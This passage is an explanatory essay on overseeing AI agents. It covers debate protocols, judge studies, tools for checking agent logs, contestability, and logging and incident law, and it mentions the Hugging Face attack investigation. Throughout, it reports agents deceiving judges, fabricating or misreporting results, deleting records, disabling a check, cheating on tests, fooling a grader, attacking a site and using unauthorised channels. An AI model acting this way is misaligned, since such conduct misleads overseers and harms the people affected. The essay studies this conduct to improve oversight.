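bits (a bit is a single yes-or-no answer). That is about 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest critic always finds the mistake.

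### When neither side can find the mistake

A dishonest debater can exploit the limits of real critics. In *Debate update*, a 2020 post, Barnes and Christiano describe debates they ran between people on physics questions. The dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but couldn't say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

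The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can prove that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number. He can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge would have trouble telling the honest objection from the dishonest one.

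The manager could face this problem too. Her assistant argues that April's sales total is correct because each of the 50,000 orders is correct. The critic knows from the bank receipts that the total is too high, but can't find the false orders. If only one order is false, the judge has to check 47,500 random orders for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial solution in the 2025 paper by changing which model has to find the mistake. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to assign each of these a probability of being true. The prover must then challenge one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins. A prover therefore gains nothing by hiding an error where nobody can find it, because the estimator can give many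 of the claims low probabilities and the prover can't show which of these probabilities are unreasonable.

The guarantee comes with several conditions:

- The prover must be able to find at least one stable way of splitting up its claim, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't decide whether the whole is true.
- The problem must be one where a correct "yes" and a correct "no" both have a proof that somebody could check with the help of human judgements.
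- The estimator needs roughly as much computing power as the prover, or somewhat more.
- The protocol protects against false claims on average over many questions, not on every single one.

If the first condition fails, an honest prover can lose with a correct argument. The researchers accept this because they would rather reject some true claims than accept false ones. The theory is still changing. A July 2026 version corrects the main theorem, which had defined stability incorrectly.

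*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the fourth condition and shows how much stability matters. In its example, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose a dishonest debater says two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the debater must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so a critic that checks one of the supposed supporters at random has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a lie (1/6 ÷ 2/3). If the debater says only 50 of the 99 support the claim, the claim can be false with just one paper misdescribed, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, the critic can win by showing that the argument is this fragile.

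The number of debates needed still grows quickly with depth. If the critic has a one-in-four chance of success at each of six levels, it reaches a false claim at the bottom once in 4⁶, or 4,096, attempts. To be 95 per cent sure of reaching one, the debaters would have to repeat the debate about 12,000 times. Checking every claim in the tree would take far more work, at over 900 billion checks. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only obtain human judgements and has no information about how people reach them.

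The claim "no agent deleted a payment record" is as fragile as a claim can be by this measure, because one exception makes it false. The manager can confirm an exception in minutes if the critic can find one. Otherwise, debate doesn't help her, and she still has to read hundreds of thousands of runs.

### Do debates help real judges?

Experiments with human judges usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer the researchers assigned it, right or wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancy.

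In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy produced no improvement. The starting figure is below the 50 per cent expected by chance because the researchers made sure that about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic.

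When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. But having several people judge each question multiplies the human time that debate is supposed to save. Replacing the people with weaker models would reduce that time, but the results were mixed. Without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that drop could be due to chance.

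Consultancy is a weak comparison, because the consultant is wrong half the time. A company's assistant is usually right, so people could do fairly well by just believing it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this more realistic case by telling participants that the model was usually but not always right. Across two studies, simple aids had no overall benefit, though reading arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. In the second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were incorrect. The manager could likewise become more confident in a false explanation if she opens a few log entries that fit it.

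Training may make debaters better at winning without making them more honest. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found benefits from debate in training, but still predicts that models will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

### What happened when a company doubled its output

Software companies already have to check far more work than before. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized firm told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged (added to the firm's software). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

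| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The developers reached the target, though AI may not explain all of the increase. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output about 1.5-fold. The firm also grew, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more changes without comment. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent. Because the total had also tripled, the number of unreviewed pull requests rose roughly ninefold.

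Other evidence points the same way, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap. But among contributors the paper classes as operators of agent fleets, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI to review code didn't report less difficulty keeping up.

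At the firm that He and colleagues studied, quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change, usually because it had caused trouble, fell slightly, and it didn't rise when individual developers adopted AI. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because engineers would have had to undo many more changes if AI had filled the software with obvious faults.

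An unchanged revert rate is much weaker evidence about faults that nobody noticed. Suppose 4 per cent of changes used to contain a fault, and engineers noticed and reverted half of those. If 8 per cent now contain a fault and engineers notice and revert only a quarter, the revert rate is still 2 per cent, but the share of changes with an unnoticed fault has tripled from 2 to 6 per cent. Engineers who read less of the code could well notice fewer faults. They may also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert, and some problems, such as code that is hard to maintain, take years to cause trouble. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability.

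The firm could find out more by having experienced engineers carefully review 385 randomly chosen changes that went in without human comment. At an hour each, this would take 385 hours, even if the firm doubled its output again.

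## Which interfaces make answers easy to check and challenge?

The screen's design also affects how long an answer takes to check. Suppose the manager asks whether any agent deleted orders in May, and the assistant replies that agent C deleted 40 duplicate orders from the Bergen shop. A well-designed screen would show her more than that sentence.

| Part of the screen | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
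| Claim | Agent C deleted 40 duplicate orders from the Bergen shop on 12 May. |
| Supporting record | C's delete command and the database's reply: "40 rows removed" |
| Surrounding context | C's previous steps, in which it compared order numbers but not dates or amounts |
| Contrary record | A note by agent B, a week earlier, that Norway's new tills had restarted their numbering from 1 |
| Coverage | The assistant read 3,988 of May's 4,000 transcripts. It did not read till or bank records. |
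| Dispute | A form for challenging the claim, attaching evidence and asking for a new examination |

The command in the supporting record proves that C deleted 40 orders, but not that they were duplicates. The context and B's note suggest that they may have been genuine orders whose numbers happened to match old ones. The till records would settle whether they were duplicates, and the coverage line shows the manager that nobody has looked at those records. The screen would be better still if it split the sentence into two claims and marked "duplicate" as C's own description.

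The contrary record is the hardest part to provide. A search for deletions will find C's command but not B's note, which is in another transcript and doesn't mention deleting anything. The assistant has to work out what would make its claim false and then search for that. If it finds nothing, the screen should list what it searched for, because an empty box could also mean a poor search.

### When the record exists but doesn't support the claim

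The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes errors in an early version of DREAMS, an AI system that runs simulations of materials. DREAMS invented results, did calculations itself instead of using its tools, and sometimes reported a yes when the tool's answer was no. In the last case, a report could link to the tool's real output and still contradict it, and a program that tested only whether the links worked would miss the error.

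In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the citations of four AI search engines. About 75 per cent of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and citations fully supported only about 52 per cent of the sentences. Answers that seemed more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. Kevin Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o's sources did not support about 30 per cent of its statements when it answered medical questions using web search.

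Both studies tested older models on web pages, so they are weak evidence about how well a current assistant cites logs. A company can measure this itself by checking a random sample of its assistant's citations. Checking 385 citations at two minutes each takes about 13 hours and gives the share of good citations to within 5 percentage points. The company should also count the claims that have no citation.

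Docent's reports cite the agent runs behind each claim, and some of these citations are very easy to check. In *Introducing Docent*, the tool's developers asked whether an agent had ever done anything completely irrelevant to its task. Docent found ten cases in which GPT-4o got stuck on a hacking exercise and began to write gibberish. The developers could open the passage where this happened with one click.

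Citations are harder to follow when a claim rests on many transcripts. Transluce's *Docent Agent*, a guide to the tool, cautions that each step of an analysis can cite only its direct inputs, not the records that earlier steps cited. If one step reads 600 transcripts and the next groups the findings, the second step can cite the findings but not the transcripts. The manager then has to follow one citation from the group to a finding and another from the finding to a transcript, and either could be wrong.

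Accurate citations can't reveal a biased choice of examples. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents may misread data, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that suit a misleading story, and that readers can't detect this from the finished report. Docent therefore also displays the query, instructions and results for each step. In one demonstration, Transluce searched for cheating on SWE-rebench, a test in which agents repair software, and found some in about 15 minutes. The query shows that the search covered only 200 successful runs. A reader who saw only the cited cases might assume they were typical of all runs.

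The display also shows what information the model was given about each run besides the transcript. By default, the model gets only the transcript, although CAISI's staff found that models were much better at judging cheating when they were also given the intended solution. A manager who can't read a database query would need someone to explain it, or a plain sentence such as "this search left out failed runs".

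### Why explanations often fail to help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only if it helps her check the answer. Fok and Weld use a maze as an example. If an AI says only that the maze has a way out, a person has to solve it to be sure. If the AI also draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer instead. An AI that rates film reviews might highlight the phrases that influenced it, such as praise for the special effects, but its rating could still be wrong if the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Likewise, C's reasoning explains why it deleted the orders but doesn't show that it should have.

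Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation made checking possible. They also recorded whether people working with the AI did better than either did alone.

| | Did better than both | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation made checking possible | 5 | 0 |
| Explanation did not | 3 | 21 |

In the three exceptions, people also beat both when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern also depends on Fok and Weld's own judgment of which explanations made checking possible, and they may have known the results when they made it.

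Simple arithmetic shows how much checking could add. Suppose the manager can explain half of all incidents without help, and the assistant is right about 60 per cent of them. If she accepts every answer, she will be right 60 per cent of the time. If she can always tell a right answer from a wrong one, and works out the rest herself, she will be right about

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, or 80 per cent.

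However, a check that can confirm an answer often can't disprove it. A bad citation doesn't prove that the claim is false, just as a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out. If the manager found a bad citation, she would have to investigate from the beginning, and the assistant would have saved her no time.

It takes more evidence to check a comparison. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI says which is closest. Fok and Weld predict that drawing only the path to that exit won't help people much in checking the answer, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit will. They haven't tested this. If they are right, an assistant that names the main cause of a failure should also show its evidence on the other likely causes.

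### Getting people to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by being right. They tested this idea in five experiments, in which 731 people had to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance meant accepting the AI's answer when it was wrong.

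| What the researchers changed | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the maze | Explanations made no difference on easy mazes but reduced overreliance on harder ones. |
| Effort needed to follow the explanation | Easier explanations reduced overreliance more. |
| Payment for a correct answer | Higher payments reduced overreliance. |

In the last experiment, people also put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes. A maze has a definite answer that anyone can recognise, so the benefits may be smaller for questions about an agent's motives. But the results give a company good reason to spend money on links to the exact line of a log, because people will often accept an answer without checking it if opening the evidence takes nearly as long as investigating the incident.

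A company can also force people to think before they accept an AI's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this on 199 people making decisions about the nutrition in meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's answer, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, measures like these made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones.

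Fok and Weld list slower decisions, more effort and lower satisfaction as drawbacks of forced checks. A manager who dislikes these checks may also find ways around them, so it makes sense to reserve them for decisions that could seriously harm somebody. For example, if a manager might discipline an employee because of an assistant's finding, the screen could show her the records and have her write down her own conclusion before it reveals the assistant's.

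### Two tools for finding out why agents failed

Developers have tried some of these ideas on real agent logs. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that summarises a run in three layers. The top layer lists the agents' plans and shows which steps they completed, failed or never started. The second describes the operations within each step, and the third contains the original log.

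Twelve developers tested DiLLS on failed jobs by Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent directs several others. One job was to find how many more questions in a 2001 article's table were about dogs than about owners. Each developer had 20 minutes to diagnose one job with DiLLS and 20 minutes to diagnose another with the chronological log. The researchers varied which jobs the developers examined with which tool.

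| Average result | Log only | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per developer | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Share of failures that all three developers examining a job reported | 20% | 58% |

Developers also found the work less demanding with DiLLS. It helped most with failures that are hard to see in individual log entries, such as bad plans and skipped steps.

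These results show that developers reported more failures in the same time, but not that they understood the jobs better. Sheng and colleagues asked participants to point to evidence, but had no list of correct diagnoses. Some of the extra failures may have been false alarms, in which case the added confidence would be harmful. The higher agreement doesn't establish accuracy either, since three people who read the same summary may repeat the same mistake.

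One participant did catch such a mistake. The agents had reported progress under a new plan, but she saw that they had only found the article's address again and still didn't have the data. The bottom layer let her check their report against the log, and she concluded that they had ignored what they had learnt under the earlier plan.

*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares repeated runs of the same job. The tool looks for points where the directing agent's messages change subject, and a model uses the messages between those points to suggest checkpoints, such as "found the share price". The user can edit, merge or split the checkpoints. A diagram then shows where each run succeeded, failed, or failed and recovered.

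A developer who had helped design the tool used it on five runs in which Magentic-One had to rebalance an investment portfolio. None of the runs finished the job. Some kept searching websites for prices until a CAPTCHA blocked them. Others got further by writing a program to fetch the prices. The comparison suggested making the agents change methods sooner when they get stuck, but the developer did not test this fix.

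Five other engineers and researchers then each had a session of about 70 minutes with InconLens, using the same portfolio job. They rated the workload between 2.2 and 2.8 on a seven-point scale and praised the tool. One said it replaced hours of comparing logs line by line. But nobody did the job without InconLens for comparison, and Yan and colleagues didn't score the diagnoses. The study therefore measured preference and perceived effort, but not speed or understanding.

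Both studies could have measured understanding by asking participants to predict what the agents would do after a specified change. Comparing runs should help people make these predictions by showing which behaviour varies, but it could mislead them if the checkpoints leave out the step that matters. For example, a diagram with one checkpoint called "cleaned the orders table" would show success whether an agent had deleted duplicates or genuine orders.

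### Changing a step and running it again

Some tools let people test an explanation by changing part of a run. Yan and colleagues describe AGDebugger, which lets a developer reset a message between agents and then follow the new branch of the run. AgentStepper lets developers stop a programming agent at chosen points and step through its work.

The manager could use such a tool to find out why C deleted the Bergen orders. She could give C a copy of the orders table with an "N" in front of the new Norwegian numbers. If C deletes the 40 orders in nearly every run with the original numbers and in none with the changed ones, the matching numbers are very probably the cause.

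*Introducing Docent* reports a simple test of whether Claude had relied on a leaked answer. Claude had solved a hacking exercise in which the hidden string appeared in a setup file. When the developers removed the string from the file, Claude could no longer solve the exercise. This is much stronger evidence that Claude had relied on the leak than a citation to the moment it opened the file.

One run is seldom enough to check an answer, because an agent can behave differently each time. CHIVE, a system from Anthropic's fellows programme, explains unexpected behaviour by editing a model's instructions and collecting 30 responses to each version. If the behaviour appears in half of the 30, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so CHIVE can detect large effects but may miss small ones. AI agents given tools for reading a model's internal activity predicted the results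 of the edits no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

In Docent, the manager can ask a coding agent to change a question or rubric in the analysis, and Transluce says that only the steps affected by the change run again. That would help her if she disagreed with the assistant's definition of "duplicate", but it wouldn't show what C would have done with different data, because it changes only the analysis and not the agents' work.

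### A salesperson who wants her orders back

The manager may have little reason to check the claim about Bergen, because 40 orders hardly affect the national total. The salesperson who took them has lost 1,200 kroner in commission, so she has more reason to check, and her till receipts make checking easier. But she has never seen the assistant's answer and may not know that an agent deleted anything.

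Kars Alfrink and colleagues proposed in 2022 that developers make AI systems contestable, meaning that people can challenge and change them at every stage from design to use. Their framework includes explanations, requests for human review, and tools that let affected people and outsiders examine the system. To make the Bergen deletion contestable, the company has to decide who may object, to whom, on what evidence and with what effect.

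| | A weak process | A stronger process |
|---|---|---|
| Who may object? | Only the manager | Anyone whose pay, order or account the agent changed, or somebody acting for them |
| To whom? | The assistant that made the claim | A named person who had no part in the deletion |
| On what evidence? | The assistant's summary | The records about her orders, and her own receipts |
| With what effect? | A comment on the report | The reviewer can restore the orders and pay the commission |

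The company must first tell her what happened. A message explaining that an AI agent removed 40 of her orders as duplicates, and listing those orders, would be enough for her to spot the mistake. She doesn't need C's whole transcript, which may contain other people's data. If an agent had refused a customer a refund, the customer would need the reason, the facts the agent relied on and a way to correct them.

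The reviewer should look at the receipts before reading the assistant's finding, since an earlier verdict can sway both people and models. Rerunning the same assistant on the same transcripts would probably produce the same answer, because the deciding evidence is in the till records rather than the transcripts. If the receipts match the deleted orders, the reviewer should also have the assistant's report corrected so that the next person to ask doesn't get the old answer.

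Objections can improve later answers too. Transluce says people can label transcripts in Docent and use the labels to guide the models that judge other transcripts. A label such as "matching numbers alone don't prove a duplicate" might prevent the same mistake in Denmark. But it wouldn't get the salesperson paid, so the company needs to connect the review to its payroll as well as its log analysis.

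A company can receive few complaints even when its agents have made many errors. If agents have wrongly deleted orders from 60 salespeople and one in ten objects, the company will hear from about six. People who lose small amounts, work irregular hours or fear their manager may be the least likely to complain. After upholding one objection, the company should therefore search for every deletion that relied only on order numbers and repay everyone affected.

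Alfrink and colleagues also want people to be able to object before a system does any harm. If the company had asked its Bergen staff before letting C delete orders, one of them might well have mentioned the new numbering.

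## Do laws that require records lead to understanding?

The salesperson in Bergen can get her orders back only if the company still has a record of the deletion and the reviewer can see it. A company may arrange this voluntarily, but some laws now require companies to keep records of what their AI systems do. Aviation and share trading have had similar rules for longer.

### What the EU AI Act requires

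The European Union's AI Act applies many of its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
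| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Give authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, monitor the system, and have competent people oversee it |

*Article 12*, as the European Commission publishes it, lists the purposes of the logs but mostly doesn't specify their contents. The logs must help people identify risks, follow the system after its sale and monitor it in use. The article sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. These systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, any input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

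Other providers must decide for themselves which events matter. One might log that agent A started agent B at 09:00:21 but leave out the instruction to "fix it". Technical standards should eventually settle some of this. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported in April that the logging standards were still drafts, with completion planned for the end of the year.

More detailed event logs might still omit what an investigator needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. It proposes that logs also record each transfer of authority, each human check and who made the final decision. Its examples, an invented hiring process and a court case about an airline's chatbot, are not enough to show that these extra entries would help investigators. But the entries would address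 an obvious gap in the sales report example, where nothing records whether B had permission to switch off the duplicate check.

The six-month legal minimum may also be too short. Suppose agents start renumbering orders in January and the accountants find the inflated sales in late December. A company that kept transcripts for only six months would have deleted those from the first half of the year, including those showing how the practice began. Some companies may struggle to retrieve even recent logs. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that mid-sized firms often can't prove that their retention policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

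*Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, on ai-act-law.eu, gives access to authorities, not to the public. Under *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, deployers must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Another article entitles some of those people to an explanation of the system's role. None of these articles gives the salesperson a general right to read the logs or question an assistant about them.

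Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, the National Law Review reports. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies often replace the model inside an agent, so the exemption may depend on whether that counts as a significant change.

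### Do these duties cover agents?

The EU AI Act doesn't mention agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the Act's existing definitions cover them. Nannini and colleagues agree, and point out that the legal requirements for an agent depend on what it is used for. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a customer service agent usually has to meet lighter transparency rules.

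The agents that prepare the manager's sales reports are therefore probably not high-risk. If she started using the agents to decide which salespeople to dismiss, they would probably become high-risk. The company could then take on a provider's duties, because it would have changed what the system is for.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify an agent as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that linked agents working towards a high-risk purpose count as one system, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting a hiring decision among ten agents. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission may still change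 them.

The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking a hacking test and ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The logging rules would probably not have applied to these agents, even if the rules had been in force. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, but that is different from keeping every transcript.

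### Incident reports in American states

California and New York have focused on incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires a report within 72 hours of the developer determining that an incident has occurred.

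A developer can only report an incident that it has noticed and understood, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten the time before discovery. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had carried out the attack.

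California's definition is also narrow. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to fool a grading program during a test of hacking skills, so lawyers could argue over whether this category applies.

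SB 53 also does not require developers to keep agents' transcripts or hire outside auditors. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill. The public will see only anonymised summaries of the incident reports.

### Flight recorders come with investigators

Airliners carry one recorder for flight data and another for sound in the cockpit. When a plane crashes, international rules require a country to open an investigation to prevent further accidents rather than assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena records and witnesses. The airline and the manufacturer may help it establish the facts, but they don't write its conclusions. The NTSB publishes its findings and recommends changes, though it can't force anyone to adopt them.

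The investigation of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 shows how much these powers add. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder stored only two hours of sound, and it recorded over the accident before anyone saved the audio. The NTSB still found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without four bolts, which caused the blowout. Boeing had no document recording the removal, but investigators found a photograph of the panel without its bolts and interviewed factory staff.

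Complete flight recordings could not have shown investigators the missing paperwork. Losing the audio still mattered, and Congress has since required 25 hours of recording on new airliners.

Agent logs are harder to interpret than flight data. A flight recorder stores measurements such as speed and altitude, whose meaning engineers know in advance. Serious air accidents are also usually obvious, while a company may never notice that its agents have been renumbering orders.

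### A complete record of share trading

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators had to combine records from many exchanges and brokers, and took almost five months to publish their account. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore ordered the industry to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in American shares and share options.

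Firms began reporting stock and options orders to the US Consolidated Audit Trail in 2020. It links the stages of each order across firms, much as a trace links agents' work. It receives hundreds of billions of records a day, and its 2025 budget was roughly $250 million.

The database helps most when regulators have a specific question. In early 2021, shares in the retailer GameStop rose sharply, and many people blamed investors who had bet against the company and had to buy shares to limit their losses. SEC staff used the trading records to examine who was buying. They found that these investors' purchases were only a small part of the buying, and that the price stayed high after most of those purchases had ended.

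However, the audit trail doesn't include futures, which are contracts to trade at a set price on a later date, because another agency regulates them. This is a serious gap, since the 2010 crash began partly in the futures market. The regulators' 2010 report emphasised one very large sale of futures. Five years later, prosecutors charged a trader in London with placing fake futures orders that they said had contributed to the crash. An assistant with access to the whole audit trail would not find that sale or the fake orders.

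The project's future became uncertain in 2025. In February, the SEC stopped requiring firms to report the names, addresses and birth years of many customers, because of the risk of a data breach. In July, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on who should pay for the database. The SEC then began reviewing the database's scope and cost.

### Can people see without knowing?

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that access to information does not necessarily lead to understanding or accountability. They list ten limits of transparency, several of which apply to agent logs. Disclosure changes little if nobody has the power to act on it. It can harm people by exposing their private details. An organisation can also hide what matters by releasing so much that nobody finds it. Looking inside a system may reveal little about how it works with the people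 and institutions around it.

AI assistants weaken the objection that there are too many records to read, but they don't give people the power to act on what they learn. An employee who learns from an assistant that an agent cut her pay still needs somebody who can restore it. Ananny and Crawford's last objection also applies to flight 1282, where the cause was how a factory organised its repairs.

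One reply is that records keep later inquiries possible. If OpenAI had deleted its agents' transcripts on 14 July, no investigator could have recovered the agents' reasoning about the attack, whatever the law required. People can also store a record before they know what questions they will use it to answer. This is a strong argument for keeping records, and Ananny and Crawford could accept it, since they object to treating disclosure as sufficient. Investigators still need access, time and the freedom to publish.

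### What the investigators at OpenAI were allowed to do

METR wants AI companies to log incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It documented 44 such incidents in a May 2026 report, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood provided some, but not all, of the access METR recommends.

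| What METR recommends | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, many with gaps, that OpenAI supplied |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | An agreement that excluded how the behaviour arose in training |

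According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI said that its own researchers could no longer use the internal model either. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to ask the company for any further data. Their agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. It also excluded the questions of whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

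OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the broad terms of the agreement. The investigators could say whether important material was missing, which is a useful safeguard. They note that OpenAI removed some details about how the internal model was trained and used, and report no other redactions that mattered to their conclusions. The NTSB, by contrast, doesn't need Boeing's permission to publish its findings about a crash.

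OpenAI originally offered the investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice and supplied more data, though it did not have to. Without those invitations, they would never have seen most of the relevant transcripts. A duty to store transcripts would not have changed this, because it would not have given them a right to return.

A law could give an independent body the right to enter the company's premises, copy records, interview staff, run the models and publish without the company's approval. Some redactions would still be justified, such as those that keep attack methods secret, but someone outside the company could rule on them. The body would also need expertise and enough money to pay for its own computing, which the investigators at OpenAI got free from the company.

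### The cost of keeping everything

Transcripts can contain customers' addresses, employees' mistakes, trade secrets and working passwords. If the manager's company runs 4,000 jobs a month, a thief who broke in could take 24,000 transcripts under a six-month retention policy and 480,000 under a ten-year one. AI agents are also a threat, since those that attacked Hugging Face were partly looking for records of other agents' runs.

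European data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, and the AI Act lets that law override the six-month minimum for how long deployers must keep logs. Aviation has a similar conflict between investigating accidents and protecting privacy. American law bars the National Transportation Safety Board from releasing cockpit sound recordings, but the agency can publish a transcript of the relevant parts.

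A company could keep full transcripts for a year, then delete most of the text but keep records of commands, permissions and changes to safeguards for longer. It could remove passwords as each record arrives, limit who can open the records, and log every search, including those by AI assistants. After a serious incident, it would suspend deletion so that investigators could see all the remaining records.

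That rule protects evidence only if somebody notices the incident in time. Renumbering orders, for example, might go unnoticed for two years. By then, the shorter record would show which numbers changed, but the agents' reasons for changing them could be gone.
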